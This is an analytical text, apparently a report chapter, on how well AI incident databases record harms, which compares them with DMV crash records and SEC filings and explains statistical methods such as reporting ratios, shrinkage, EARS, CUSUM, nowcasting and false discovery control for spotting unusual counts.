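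The Weber effect may not be general. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) looked for it in American reports on 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Reports rose during the first quarters on sale but did not then collapse as expected, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*. AdverseEvents (2014), the healthcare informatics company behind the study, announced that it had debunked the effect. The company had an interest in showing that the FDA's data were reliable, so its wording deserves some caution. Weber's finding could also hold for British doctors in the 1980s but not for the modern American system, where drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. An AI monitor should therefore measure how reporting changes after a launch instead of assuming a standard curve.

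Publicity can distort reports at any point in a product's life. Notoriety bias means people notice and report a harm because they have heard that the product causes it. Stimulated reporting is the wave of reports that follows a warning, a lawsuit or heavy news coverage. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, including 50 of heart attacks and 50 of liver damage, and both shares are normal for other drugs. A law firm then advertises for heart attack patients, and 450 more reports arrive. Heart attacks now make up 34% of the drug's reports, almost seven times the normal share, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. The share for liver damage falls from 5% to 3.4%, so a real increase in liver damage of about 40% would not show up in the comparison. Analysts can limit the problem by dating every report and repeating the calculation with only those that arrived before the publicity.

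AI incident databases can also generate such publicity. Abraham and colleagues report that an editor at the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study. People who read the article may have been quicker to recognise and report a deepfake scam, and a news-based monitor could have collected the article as new evidence.

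The same researchers tried to measure how much attention inflates the number of deepfake incidents. They modelled monthly incidents from 2017 to 2025, using the popularity of eight deepfake programs to represent exposure and worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" to measure attention. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 88% higher. This estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from a 15% decrease to a fourfold increase. Incidents could also be raising the number of searches, because a shocking deepfake makes people search for the word.

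### Self-driving collisions in California

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and to report the miles its cars drive. Companies that don't report face penalties. News interest doesn't affect what enters this record, so Abraham and colleagues used it to test how well the AI Incident Database tracks the same technology. They compared monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74, so either the length or the dates are wrong.

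| | AI Incident Database | California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| What is included | Harms and near harms that somebody submits, from anywhere | Collisions of companies testing in California |
| Highest monthly count | 4 | 22 |
| Months with nothing recorded | 54% | None |
| Detected changes in level | Feb 2021, Oct 2022, Nov 2024 | Apr 2020, Feb 2021, Dec 2021, Aug 2023, Nov 2024 |

The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The researchers also shifted one series forwards and backwards by up to six months, in case the news lagged behind. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and none of the lags gave a statistically significant correlation.

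They then sorted each month of both series into one of six phases, from no known incidents to routine but contained harm. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, or almost no agreement beyond chance. Only two changes in level appeared in both series, in February 2021 and November 2024.

In October 2023, a car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, the average level of incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to a surge in coverage. The increase could easily have been due to chance, but anyone relying on the database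 alone would not have known that collisions had fallen.

### How severe the California test was

A correlation of 0.123 looks terrible next to 1, but a small database couldn't have got near 1 even with perfectly unbiased reporting. Suppose it catches each collision with the same probability p, regardless of how newsworthy the collision is. If μ is the average number of collisions a month and V is their variance, the expected correlation is:

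r = √[pV ÷ (pV + (1 − p)μ)]

The DMV's 793 collisions average about 10 a month, while the database averaged about 0.8 self-driving incidents a month, or 8% as many. If the monthly number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5, which would fit a maximum of 22, the variance V is 25 and the expected correlation between the two monthly counts is only 0.42. It is below 1 because drawing less than one incident a month adds noise.

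The observed 0.123 is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about −0.09 to 0.33 because it is based on so few months. The upper end is still below 0.42, so the database probably did worse than an unbiased sample of the same size would have. But most of the gap between 0.123 and 1 comes from the small number of incidents and is not evidence of bias.

The phase comparison gave an even worse result, with the two records agreeing in 13 of the 85 months (15.3%). The database had no incidents in 46 of those months, and the researchers' rules put all 46 in the phase for no known incidents. The DMV record had collisions every month, so it never entered that phase, and the two records could not agree in any of the 46 months. All 13 agreements came from the other 39 months, where chance would have produced about 8. Agreement in those 39 months was still poor, but much better than 15.3% suggests.

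The two shared changes in level are also weaker evidence than they seem. All the detected dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, as expected if the software considered only every fifth month, a common default. That would leave only about 14 possible dates, so at least two of the database's three changes would match the DMV's by chance about a quarter of the time.

A larger problem is that the records count different kinds of event. The database's 75 self-driving incidents, which go back to 2014, include near misses, software faults and events outside California. Abraham and colleagues rated only three of them as substantial in impact: the Cruise accident, a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires, and an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driver assistance software. The last two would never appear in a list of test car collisions. Most DMV reports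 concern minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The comparison therefore mixes up whether the news misses collisions with whether the database is about collisions at all. A fairer test would search the database for each collision reported to the DMV, which would give a true reporting rate like those in the drug studies.

From December 2020 to November 2024, test cars drove 23.4 million miles. The database's monthly incident count was flat over that period, while the number of incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, not greater danger, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because chance would produce a trend this large about 27% of the time if the true rate had not changed.

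The level of the rate is even less reliable than its trend. The database's 39 incidents in that period give 1.67 per million miles, close to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Abraham and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since the incidents come from several states and the miles only from California. The collisions in the DMV's own records would give a rate of roughly 20 per million miles, though most of those would not have been reported to the police. Even with good exposure data, a rate is unreliable if most of the harms are missing from the count.

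The California comparison is strong evidence against inferring trends from a series with only one incident a month. It is weaker evidence about categories with many more incidents, such as deepfake fraud, which have no equivalent of the DMV.

### Compulsory records that leave harms out

California's rule works because a collision is easy to recognise and the company cannot choose whether to report it. Other legal duties produce a much less complete record. Publicly traded American companies must describe their important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can face liability if they mislead investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had submitted filings both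 before and after the incident.

A filing made before an incident can't describe it, so the study checked whether the company had named the same type of risk, using MIT's 24 risk categories. It also searched later filings for any report of the incident or response to it. Even though matching by risk type is lenient, half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not mention before or afterwards. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7%).

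Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet's filings, for instance, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The legal test is whether a reasonable investor would care, and such an investor might not care about a harm that costs the company nothing.

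Anyone choosing a fuller record to test an AI monitor should therefore first check what the law requires it to include. Securities filings would be a poor benchmark because they omit harms that the news-based databases contain. The EU's reports of serious incidents could be a better one if the authorities let researchers use them, but the reports will omit anything below the legal threshold.

### What the news selects

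Where a harm occurs strongly affects whether it is recorded. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population.

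However, each database's African share should be compared with Africa's share of AI use rather than of population, because people in many African countries have less access to AI. If Africans used AI a quarter as much per person as everyone else, and each use carried the same risk, the continent would account for about 5% of incidents. The AI Incident Database's share would then be close to the expected level, and the OECD's far too low. Without figures for AI use, it is impossible to say how much of the gap consists of missing reports. But the threefold difference between the databases must come largely from how they define and collect incidents, since both cover the same continent over the same years. The AI Incident Database's editors search African news and fact-checking sites, which may explain its higher share.

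Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and other harms that spread in public. Iradukunda suggests that harms inside institutions rarely appear because they are harder to discover. A faulty credit model at a Lagos bank, for example, might reject thousands of people without any of them learning that software was responsible. Some serious misuse emerges only through specialist research. In July 2026, a report revealed that members of the armed group Boko Haram had used several widely available chatbots to plan attacks and to design and troubleshoot weapons.

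A few people can also strongly influence what a database contains. Agarwal and Nene found that in May 2024 four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents, and that its eight most common news sources were all British or American. The contributor base has widened since, but Mengesha and colleagues still found that only 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. If one of the busiest contributors changed jobs, the number of recorded incidents might drop for reasons unrelated to AI. A single research site supplies the largest block of records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents.

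News outlets also favour harms that happen suddenly and leave written records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence on a chatbot and other slow-building harms seldom produce an event that a journalist can report. None of its records contains a child's own account. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which examines how organisations respond to incidents, notes that lawsuits, regulators' orders and settlements become public more often than other responses. If a company quietly fixes a chatbot after a complaint, there may be no public record of the problem or the fix.

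Reporters cover feared harms as well as actual ones. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined 600 American entries in the OECD monitor about AI affecting workers, from January 2023 to August 2024. The monitor had marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of its entries overall. In arts and entertainment, the figure was 70%. That period included the Hollywood strikes, when actors and writers spoke publicly about what AI might do to their jobs. Warehouse workers whose shifts are set by an algorithm have less access to reporters, so the mix of entries probably depends as much on who gets quoted as on who is at risk.

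### More incidents, but a smaller share of AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. Over time, some themes' share of the coverage has grown, some themes' share has shrunk, and others' has risen and fallen. A theme's share can shrink even while its incidents become more frequent, if reports on other themes grow faster.

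The same can happen to incidents as a whole. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents seem to attract more coverage than before but have declined as a share of all AI news, although a conference presentation by the OECD team describes the rate as stable. In either case, AI news overall grew at least as fast as news of incidents. The share depends on how many stories appear about company results, new products and investment, so it can't show that AI became safer or that the risk stayed the same. If that coverage doubles while the number of injuries stays the same, the share of incidents falls by nearly half.

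The share of AI stories that report incidents is a better check for the effect of publicity. If journalists had only been writing more about AI in general, incident stories would have grown in step with other AI stories, as they roughly did. The Loss of Control Observatory made a similar comparison with the volume of posts on X and found that incidents had grown faster. These comparisons cannot replace a measure of exposure because they do not account for how much people use AI.

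Some of the growth in the monitor's counts may also come from the OECD's switch to language models in November 2024, unless the OECD has since used them to sort the older articles too.

The AI Incident Database also grew quickly, with incidents rising by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. However, the security blog RockCyber cites an analysis which found that a dip in the database's intake in 2022 came from a limit on collection, not from fewer incidents. Growth measured from 2022 will therefore look too fast.

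### Estimating the incidents that no source recorded

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose a news monitor finds 60 chatbot incidents in a year and a complaints database finds 80, and that 16 incidents are in both. The news monitor therefore found 16 of the 80 incidents on the other list, or 20%. If it found 20% of all incidents, its 60 imply a total of 300. In general:

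estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) ÷ incidents in both

The estimated total here is 60 × 80 ÷ 16 = 300 incidents. The two lists contain 124 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 176 that appear in neither. With only 16 shared incidents, chance alone gives this total a range of about 190 to 410.

Matching errors change the estimate a lot. If the software recognises only 8 of the 16 shared incidents, because reports of the others are in different languages or name different companies, the estimate doubles to 600. If it finds all 16 but also matches 8 pairs of unrelated incidents, the count rises to 24 and the estimate drops to 200. A monitor that is bad at matching across languages would therefore greatly overestimate how many incidents it is missing.

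The method also assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. AI databases clearly violate this assumption. Agarwal and Nene list the AIAAIC Repository as the submitter of 25 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and *The Agent Incident Registry* relies on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some events in other languages. If copying raised the overlap in the example from 16 to 32, the estimate would fall to 150, half the true number.

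Even sources that never copy each other tend to find the same prominent incidents. Suppose there are 300 incidents, 100 dramatic and 200 obscure, and two sources independently have a 50% chance of finding each dramatic incident and a 5% chance of finding each obscure one. Each source would find about 60 incidents. They would share about 25 dramatic ones and perhaps one obscure one, so the capture-recapture formula would give a total of roughly 140. That estimate would miss more than half of the incidents, and no one could detect the shortfall from the data alone.

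Sources that cover mostly different incidents cause the opposite error. If one collects only English articles and the other only Portuguese ones, they will share very few incidents and the estimate will be far too high. With three or more sources, analysts can model some of these relationships, but they must still assume something about the incidents that no source found.

For AI incidents, the result is usually best read as a rough minimum, provided that people have checked the matches and removed known copies. Two news databases are a poor pair of lists because both depend on the same journalists. News and hospital records would be better, since doctors write notes whether or not journalists cover the case. No method of this kind can count harms that have no chance of entering any list, such as those whose victims never learn that AI was involved.

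### When a trend can survive a biased record

A common defence of incomplete data is that trends remain valid if the bias is stable. If a database always catches 6% of incidents, a doubling of incidents will double its count, and nobody needs to know that the figure is 6%. The argument is correct as far as it goes. The recorded count is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

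If a monitor's count rises 3.5-fold in three years, the count alone can't establish whether the danger per use has risen. If use tripled and the share of incidents recorded rose by a fifth, those two changes would explain the increase without any rise in the danger per use. But if that share fell by half while use tripled, the danger per use would have more than doubled.

Drug safety has clear cases in which the share of harms that gets reported must have changed. In Ghana, reports of drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). More health workers probably learned to report, since medicines in Ghana almost certainly did not become ten times as dangerous in six years.

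American data are harder to interpret. Reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. This implies that prescriptions grew by about 40%, so serious reports per prescription nearly doubled. Even after adjusting for prescriptions, the counts don't show whether the drugs became more dangerous or doctors and companies reported more.

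There are reasons to expect the share of AI incidents that gets reported to change. Before 2019, deepfake incidents could take years to reach the AI Incident Database, but the median delay since 2021 has been one day, according to Abraham and colleagues. Faster reporting makes a year look worse than one whose incidents are still being added. Individual failures may also stop being news as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that this growing under-reporting outweighs the extra reports that public attention produces. That would make the recorded trend too low, but the proposal does not measure either effect.

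Company filings changed even faster. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT's release and several new laws came during this period, and companies began to name many kinds of AI risk at about the same time.

The assumption that bias is stable is most plausible over short periods, when the sources, software and staff stay the same and there is no burst of publicity. A monitor can reasonably compare this week's reports of dosing errors in Portuguese with last month's, but comparing 2022 with 2025 requires much more evidence. Stability over time does not justify comparing Portuguese with German, because a constant bias can still be much larger in one language than in the other.

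The best check is for a monitor to measure directly, every year, the share of harms it records. It could take a random sample of harms from a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as DMV collision reports, and count how many it had recorded. The sample has to be large. If the monitor records about 8% of harms, yearly samples of 200 would reveal a change only if the share rose to about 14%, while samples of 1,000 would reveal a rise to between 10% and 11%.

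## Statistical theory on when a count is unusual

Every threshold for an unusual count depends on an expected count, because twelve incidents in a month could be an emergency for one chatbot and fewer than usual for another. Analysts can estimate that expected count from other systems in the same database, as disproportionality methods do, or from the system's own past, as time-series rules do. Drug safety centres mainly use disproportionality, and epidemiologists mainly use time series.

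### Comparing a system with other systems

Suppose a monitor holds 2,000 entries, which its staff believe are separate incidents. System X appears in 100 of them, harm H in 80, and both in 12.

| | Harm H | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Other systems | 68 | 1,832 | 1,900 |
| Total | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of X's incidents by its share of all other systems' incidents. If a, b, c and d are the four inner cells, read row by row, then:

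PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 12% ÷ 3.58% = 3.35

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (12 × 1,832) ÷ (88 × 68) = 3.67

*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the PRR slightly differently, as X's share of the incidents with harm H divided by its share of the incidents without H, which gives 3.27.

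The information component (IC) uses the expected count, E, which is how many joint incidents there would be if X and H were unrelated. X accounts for 5% of all entries, so it should also account for 5% of the 80 incidents with harm H, or 4. The observed count, O, is 12. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a group of diabetes drugs, uses this form:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 ÷ 4.5) = 1.47

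An IC of 0 means that the count is as expected, and each additional point means a doubling.

Twelve incidents could still be bad luck, so most cut-offs apply to the lower end of a range of plausible values. For the ROR, the 95% range is:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

This gives 1.92 to 7.04. The lower limit of the IC is IC − 3.3 ÷ √(O + 0.5) − 2 ÷ (O + 0.5)^1.5, which comes to 0.50. The table below applies the usual cut-offs, as listed in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). Chi-squared measures how far the whole table of counts departs from what chance would produce.

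| Measure | Usual cut-off | With 12 joint entries | After removing 8 duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 3.35 (chi-squared 15.4) | 1.21 (chi-squared 0.01) |
| ROR | Lower limit above 1, with at least 3 reports | 3.67 (lower limit 1.92) | 1.22 (lower limit 0.44) |
| IC | Lower limit above 0 | 1.47 (lower limit 0.50) | 0.23 (lower limit −1.53) |

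System X passes every test. Suppose staff then find that 8 of the 12 joint entries are duplicates and remove them from every cell and total. Four joint incidents remain, against an expected 3.3, and X now fails every test, even though the duplicates were only 0.4% of the database.

Drug safety specialists call a result above the cut-off a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It is closer to an alert than a signal, because nobody has read the reports yet. Cutroneo and colleagues treat such results as a first screening, after which someone must check whether the suspected reaction is new and whether the individual cases support it.

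The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that the choice of cut-off matters much more than the choice of ratio. To reduce false alerts, it recommends requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio. A drug that raises a risk by only 40% may never reach a ratio of 2, however many reports arrive.

### Why analysts shrink small counts

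Simple ratios are unreliable when counts are small. Suppose an obscure system has two incidents, a rare harm has ten, and one incident involves both. The expected count is 0.01, so the observed count is 100 times the expected one. The ROR is 221, and even its lower limit is 12.8, though the formula for that limit assumes large samples and fails with a single incident. Only the three-report minimum prevents an alert. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, the analysis plan for a study of multiple sclerosis drugs, notes that chance occurrences of a rare event can easily produce false signals.

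Shrinkage pulls ratios of observed to expected incidents towards 1, most strongly when there is little data. With one observed incident and 0.01 expected, the ratio is 100, and adding 0.5 to both counts reduces it to 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or 2.9. With 100 observed and one expected, the ratio is also 100, but the same adjustment reduces it only to 67.

The 0.5 comes from a simple model. It assumes that the observed count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, with an average of λ × E. Here λ is the true ratio of observed to expected incidents. Before seeing a pair's count, the analyst assumes that its λ comes from a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with an average of 1. The best estimate after seeing the count is then:

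λ = (O + α) ÷ (E + α)

The constant α sets the strength of the shrinkage. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) cites a recommended value of 0.5, which gives 2.78 for system X. The base-2 logarithm of 2.78 is 1.47, the same as the IC.

The gamma-Poisson shrinker, which William DuMouchel introduced in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), estimates the shrinkage from the data. He designed it for tables with millions of cells, most of them containing 0 or 1, and tried it on the FDA's drug reports. It assumes that the λ values come from a mixture of two gamma curves:

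λ ~ w × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × Gamma(α₂, β₂)

One curve can describe the many ordinary pairs, with ratios near 1, and the other can describe the few with much higher ratios. Software finds the five constants that best fit the whole table, then updates the estimate for each pair using its own count. A pair with a large excess probably belongs to the curve for high ratios, so the model shrinks its estimate less. Analysts report the geometric mean of the plausible values of λ. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) derives this mean by averaging the logarithms of those values and converting back. For alerts, analysts use a more cautious figure, EB05, which λ has a 95% chance of exceeding. According to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025), the common cut-off for EB05 is 2.

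One two-by-two table is not enough to calculate the full model, but the version with a single gamma curve gives system X an EB05 of 1.62. X would not trigger an alert under that rule, even though it meets the criteria for PRR, ROR and IC. This is reasonable, since the twelve entries are good evidence that the ratio exceeds 1 but weaker evidence that it exceeds 2.

A yes-or-no threshold also discards useful information. Tan and colleagues compare two pairs that both have an estimated ratio of 1.5. The first has a plausible range of 1.05 to 4.95, and the second has a range of 1.45 to 1.65. Both would trigger an alert under a rule that requires a lower limit above 1, but only the first ratio could plausibly be almost 5. An analyst with time for one investigation should probably investigate the first pair.

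### When one product hides another

Masking happens when so many reports link one product to a harm that the harm no longer looks unusual for other products. Suppose a scandal over another system, Y, adds 500 incidents to the original 2,000, and 300 of them involve harm H. H's share of incidents involving systems other than X rises from 3.6% to 15.3%. H still accounts for 12 of X's 100 incidents, but X's PRR for H falls from 3.35 to 0.78, so it no longer triggers an alert.

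Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the suspected competitor. Leaving out Y restores X's ratio to 3.35. An AI incident monitor could do this automatically for the two or three most reported products, because a chatbot with most of the users will probably also have most of the incidents.

Removing one product doesn't help when a whole class shares the problem. If all chatbots give wrong doses equally often, comparing them with each other gives each a ratio of about 1. Comparing them with all AI systems would give almost any chatbot a high ratio for wrong doses, because the comparison includes systems that can't give dosing advice, such as facial recognition cameras, and these lower the expected count. Tan and colleagues call such impossible combinations structural zeros. Cutroneo and colleagues prefer to start with the full database and use narrower comparisons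 as a check. For AI, the narrower comparison seems essential, because different kinds of AI system have much less in common than different pills do.

### Why a high ratio is not a high risk

Two chatbots have a million users each. Users report 100 incidents for the first, including 12 wrong doses, and 1,000 for the second, including 36 wrong doses. Wrong doses make up 12% of the first chatbot's reported incidents and 3.6% of the second's, so the first has the higher PRR. But if users of both are equally likely to report incidents, the second gives three times as many wrong doses per user.

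None of these formulas adjusts for exposure or under-reporting. If a company made its chatbot twice as dangerous in every respect, its ratios would barely change. If it fixed one common fault, the ratios for every other harm would rise, because each of those harms would make up a larger share of the remaining reports. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise against using these measures to compare the safety of drugs, and the same advice should apply to chatbot safety rankings.

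### Comparing a count with its own past

Time-series rules can detect a harm that rises across all products at once, but disproportionality analysis can't. The time-series rules differ from each other mainly in how much history they need.

| Method | Baseline | Alarm rule |
|---|---|---|
| EARS C1 | Previous 7 periods | Count more than 3 standard deviations above the mean |
| EARS C2 | 7 periods, ending 3 periods before the current one | Same as C1 |
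| EARS C3 | Same as C2 | C2 scores above 1, added over 3 periods, exceed 2 |
| Cumulative sum | A fixed expected count | Accumulated excess passes a set limit |
| Farrington | Similar weeks in previous years, usually five | Count above the upper limit that a regression predicts |

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for situations with little historical data, such as a large public event. EARS usually uses daily counts, but weekly counts suit most AI incidents better. Its C1 score is the current count minus the baseline mean, divided by the baseline's standard deviation.

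Suppose a monitor records 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 2 dosing incidents in nine ordinary weeks, then 3, 4 and 5 in the next three. C1 never raises an alarm. Its score is 2.4 in week 10. In week 11, the high count from week 10 enters the baseline and raises both the mean and the standard deviation, and the score stays below the alarm threshold of 3 through week 12. C2 leaves the two most recent weeks out of its baseline, so in week 11 the baseline still contains only ordinary weeks, and the score reaches 3.7 and raises an alarm.

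EARS works poorly when incidents are rare. After seven weeks with no incidents, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined, so operators have to set a minimum by hand.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small increases that last. It adds up how far each count exceeds the expected level, and never falls below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + count − expected count − k)

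The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. With an expected count of 1, an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm limit of 4, a steady two incidents a week adds 0.5 to the sum each week and raises an alarm in the ninth week. Under the EARS rules, two incidents a week would soon become the baseline. The disadvantage of a CUSUM is that someone must choose the expected count and update it when the number of users grows.

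The Farrington method, which British public health statisticians developed for weekly laboratory reports, estimates the expected count from several years of data. It fits a regression to the same few weeks of each previous year, allows for a long-term trend, and gives less weight to weeks with past outbreaks so that they don't raise the threshold. A common form of the threshold is:

U = μ × [1 + ⅔ × z × √V ÷ μ]^1.5

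Here μ is the expected count, V is the variance of the prediction error, and z sets how strict the threshold is. With a z of 2.58, the count should exceed U in about one of every 200 ordinary weeks. Public health agencies often also require at least five cases in the last four weeks.

The threshold depends heavily on the variance. For independent events, the variance equals the mean, so an expected count of 4 gives a threshold of about 10. The threshold rises to about 13 if the variance is twice the mean, and to about 32 if it is twelve times the mean. Accounting for uncertainty in the expected count would raise these thresholds further.

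Abraham and colleagues report variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on self-driving cars and deepfakes. When they counted self-driving incidents by the date they happened, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean. They attribute the difference to their other analysis, which used report dates. A monitor that removes duplicates and uses incident dates can therefore set much lower thresholds without more false alarms.

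Few AI products have the history that Farrington's method needs. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so even in late 2026 a five-year baseline would include a year without it. AI harms also have no obvious equivalent of the flu season, although school terms, elections and the tax season might affect some of them. For most products, the practical choice is between EARS and a CUSUM.

Including a trend in the expected count can also hide a real increase. Abraham and colleagues looked for months in which deepfake incidents were at least two standard deviations above normal, after allowing for attention and the popularity of deepfake tools. They found none, although incidents rose from fewer than one a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards. Their regression included an accelerating trend, so steady growth was included in the expected count.

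A separate method that searches for lasting changes in level did find a rise, which began in March 2022 and persisted for 43 months. The researchers link it to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion. But both came out in 2023, so the start date remains unexplained.

### Incidents that have not yet arrived

The latest month in a database almost always looks quiet because many of its incidents have not arrived yet. Correcting for this is called nowcasting. The simplest method divides the recorded count by the share of incidents that normally arrive by that point:

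estimated incidents = recorded incidents ÷ share normally recorded by now

If 40% of incidents normally reach the monitor within the month and it has recorded 6, the estimated total is 15, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28.

The mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents and the median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021 are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean greatly without affecting the median. The mean for the deepfake incidents was 17 days, and the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving delays implies a median of about 17 days. The delay for self-driving incidents was therefore 10 times as long by the mean and about 17 times as long by the median.

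The deepfake data suit nowcasting well, since 97.7% of recent incidents arrived within four months. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the last four months and multiplied the latest count by no more than five. For self-driving incidents they used a six-month window, but their fitted curve implies that about 18% arrive after six months, so the counts for months just before the window would still be too low.

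Multiplying by five also makes a single recent incident count as five, which could cross a threshold by itself. It is safer to reduce the expected count than to scale up the recorded one. Suppose a normal month eventually has 10 incidents, 40% of which should have arrived by now. If the monitor has recorded 6, it should compare that count with 4. Chance alone would produce 6 or more about 21% of the time, so there is no reason for an alarm.

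The share of reports that normally arrives by a given time must be estimated from recent data. Correcting today's deepfake counts for the years-long delays common before 2019 would make them too high. Delays probably also differ by language. If Portuguese reports normally take a month longer than English ones, using a single correction for both would underestimate a new harm in Portugal during the month when a warning would be most useful.

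### The price of looking everywhere

A monitor that tracks every combination of 50 systems, 20 harms and 30 languages has 30,000 series. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, staff get about 300 false alerts a week. If 20 series also contain a real problem and all 20 cause alerts that week, only about 6% of the week's alerts are true.

The figure of 300 assumes that each series has enough incidents to set a threshold with a 1% error rate. Existing databases are far too small for that. The OECD's monitor produces about 70 to 210 incidents and hazards a week, so if each belonged to one series, there couldn't be 300 alerts. An average series would receive one incident every three to eight years. Dividing data this finely makes sense for social media posts, which arrive in the millions, but in a database of news incidents it mostly produces empty series.

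Drug researchers often neglect the problem. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 studies, most of which did not deal adequately with multiple testing. One solution is false discovery control, which limits the expected share of alerts that are false. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works as follows:

1. For each series, calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a count at least that high.
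2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its rank × q ÷ the number of series, where q is the acceptable share of false alerts.
4. Issue alerts for that series and all those ranked above it.

With 30,000 series and q set at 10%, a single alert would require a p-value below about 3 in a million. If 20 series qualify, the limit for the twentieth-smallest p-value is about 67 in a million, and on average no more than 2 of the 20 alerts should be false. The limit is therefore looser in a week with several real problems than in a quiet week.

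The guarantee holds if the series are independent, and also for many kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, covers any kind of dependence, but with 30,000 series its limits are about eleven times as strict. One news story that appears in 30 languages can make alerts cluster, so a monitor should group alerts about the same product before giving them to staff.

With the likelihood ratio tests that Tan and colleagues review, each system needs only one test instead of one for each of its 20 harms. For each harm, software calculates how much better the data fit a raised rate than a normal rate, then keeps only the largest value. It then simulates thousands of tables in which the system has no unusual harms and records the largest value in each. The software raises an alert only if the real value exceeds, for example, 99% of the simulated ones. At that threshold,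 a single pass over 50 systems would have only about a 40% chance of producing any false alerts.

### Pooling across languages

Combining counts across languages is often the best way to detect a problem that affects all of them. Suppose a chatbot normally causes an average of half an incident a week in each of ten languages, and an update triples the rate everywhere. To keep the weekly false-alarm rate below 1%, each language needs a threshold of four incidents. In a given week after the update, the chance that at least one language reaches its threshold is about 49%. The combined count needs a threshold of twelve to meet the same limit, and the chance of reaching that is 82%. It also produces fewer false alarms than checking the ten languages separately.

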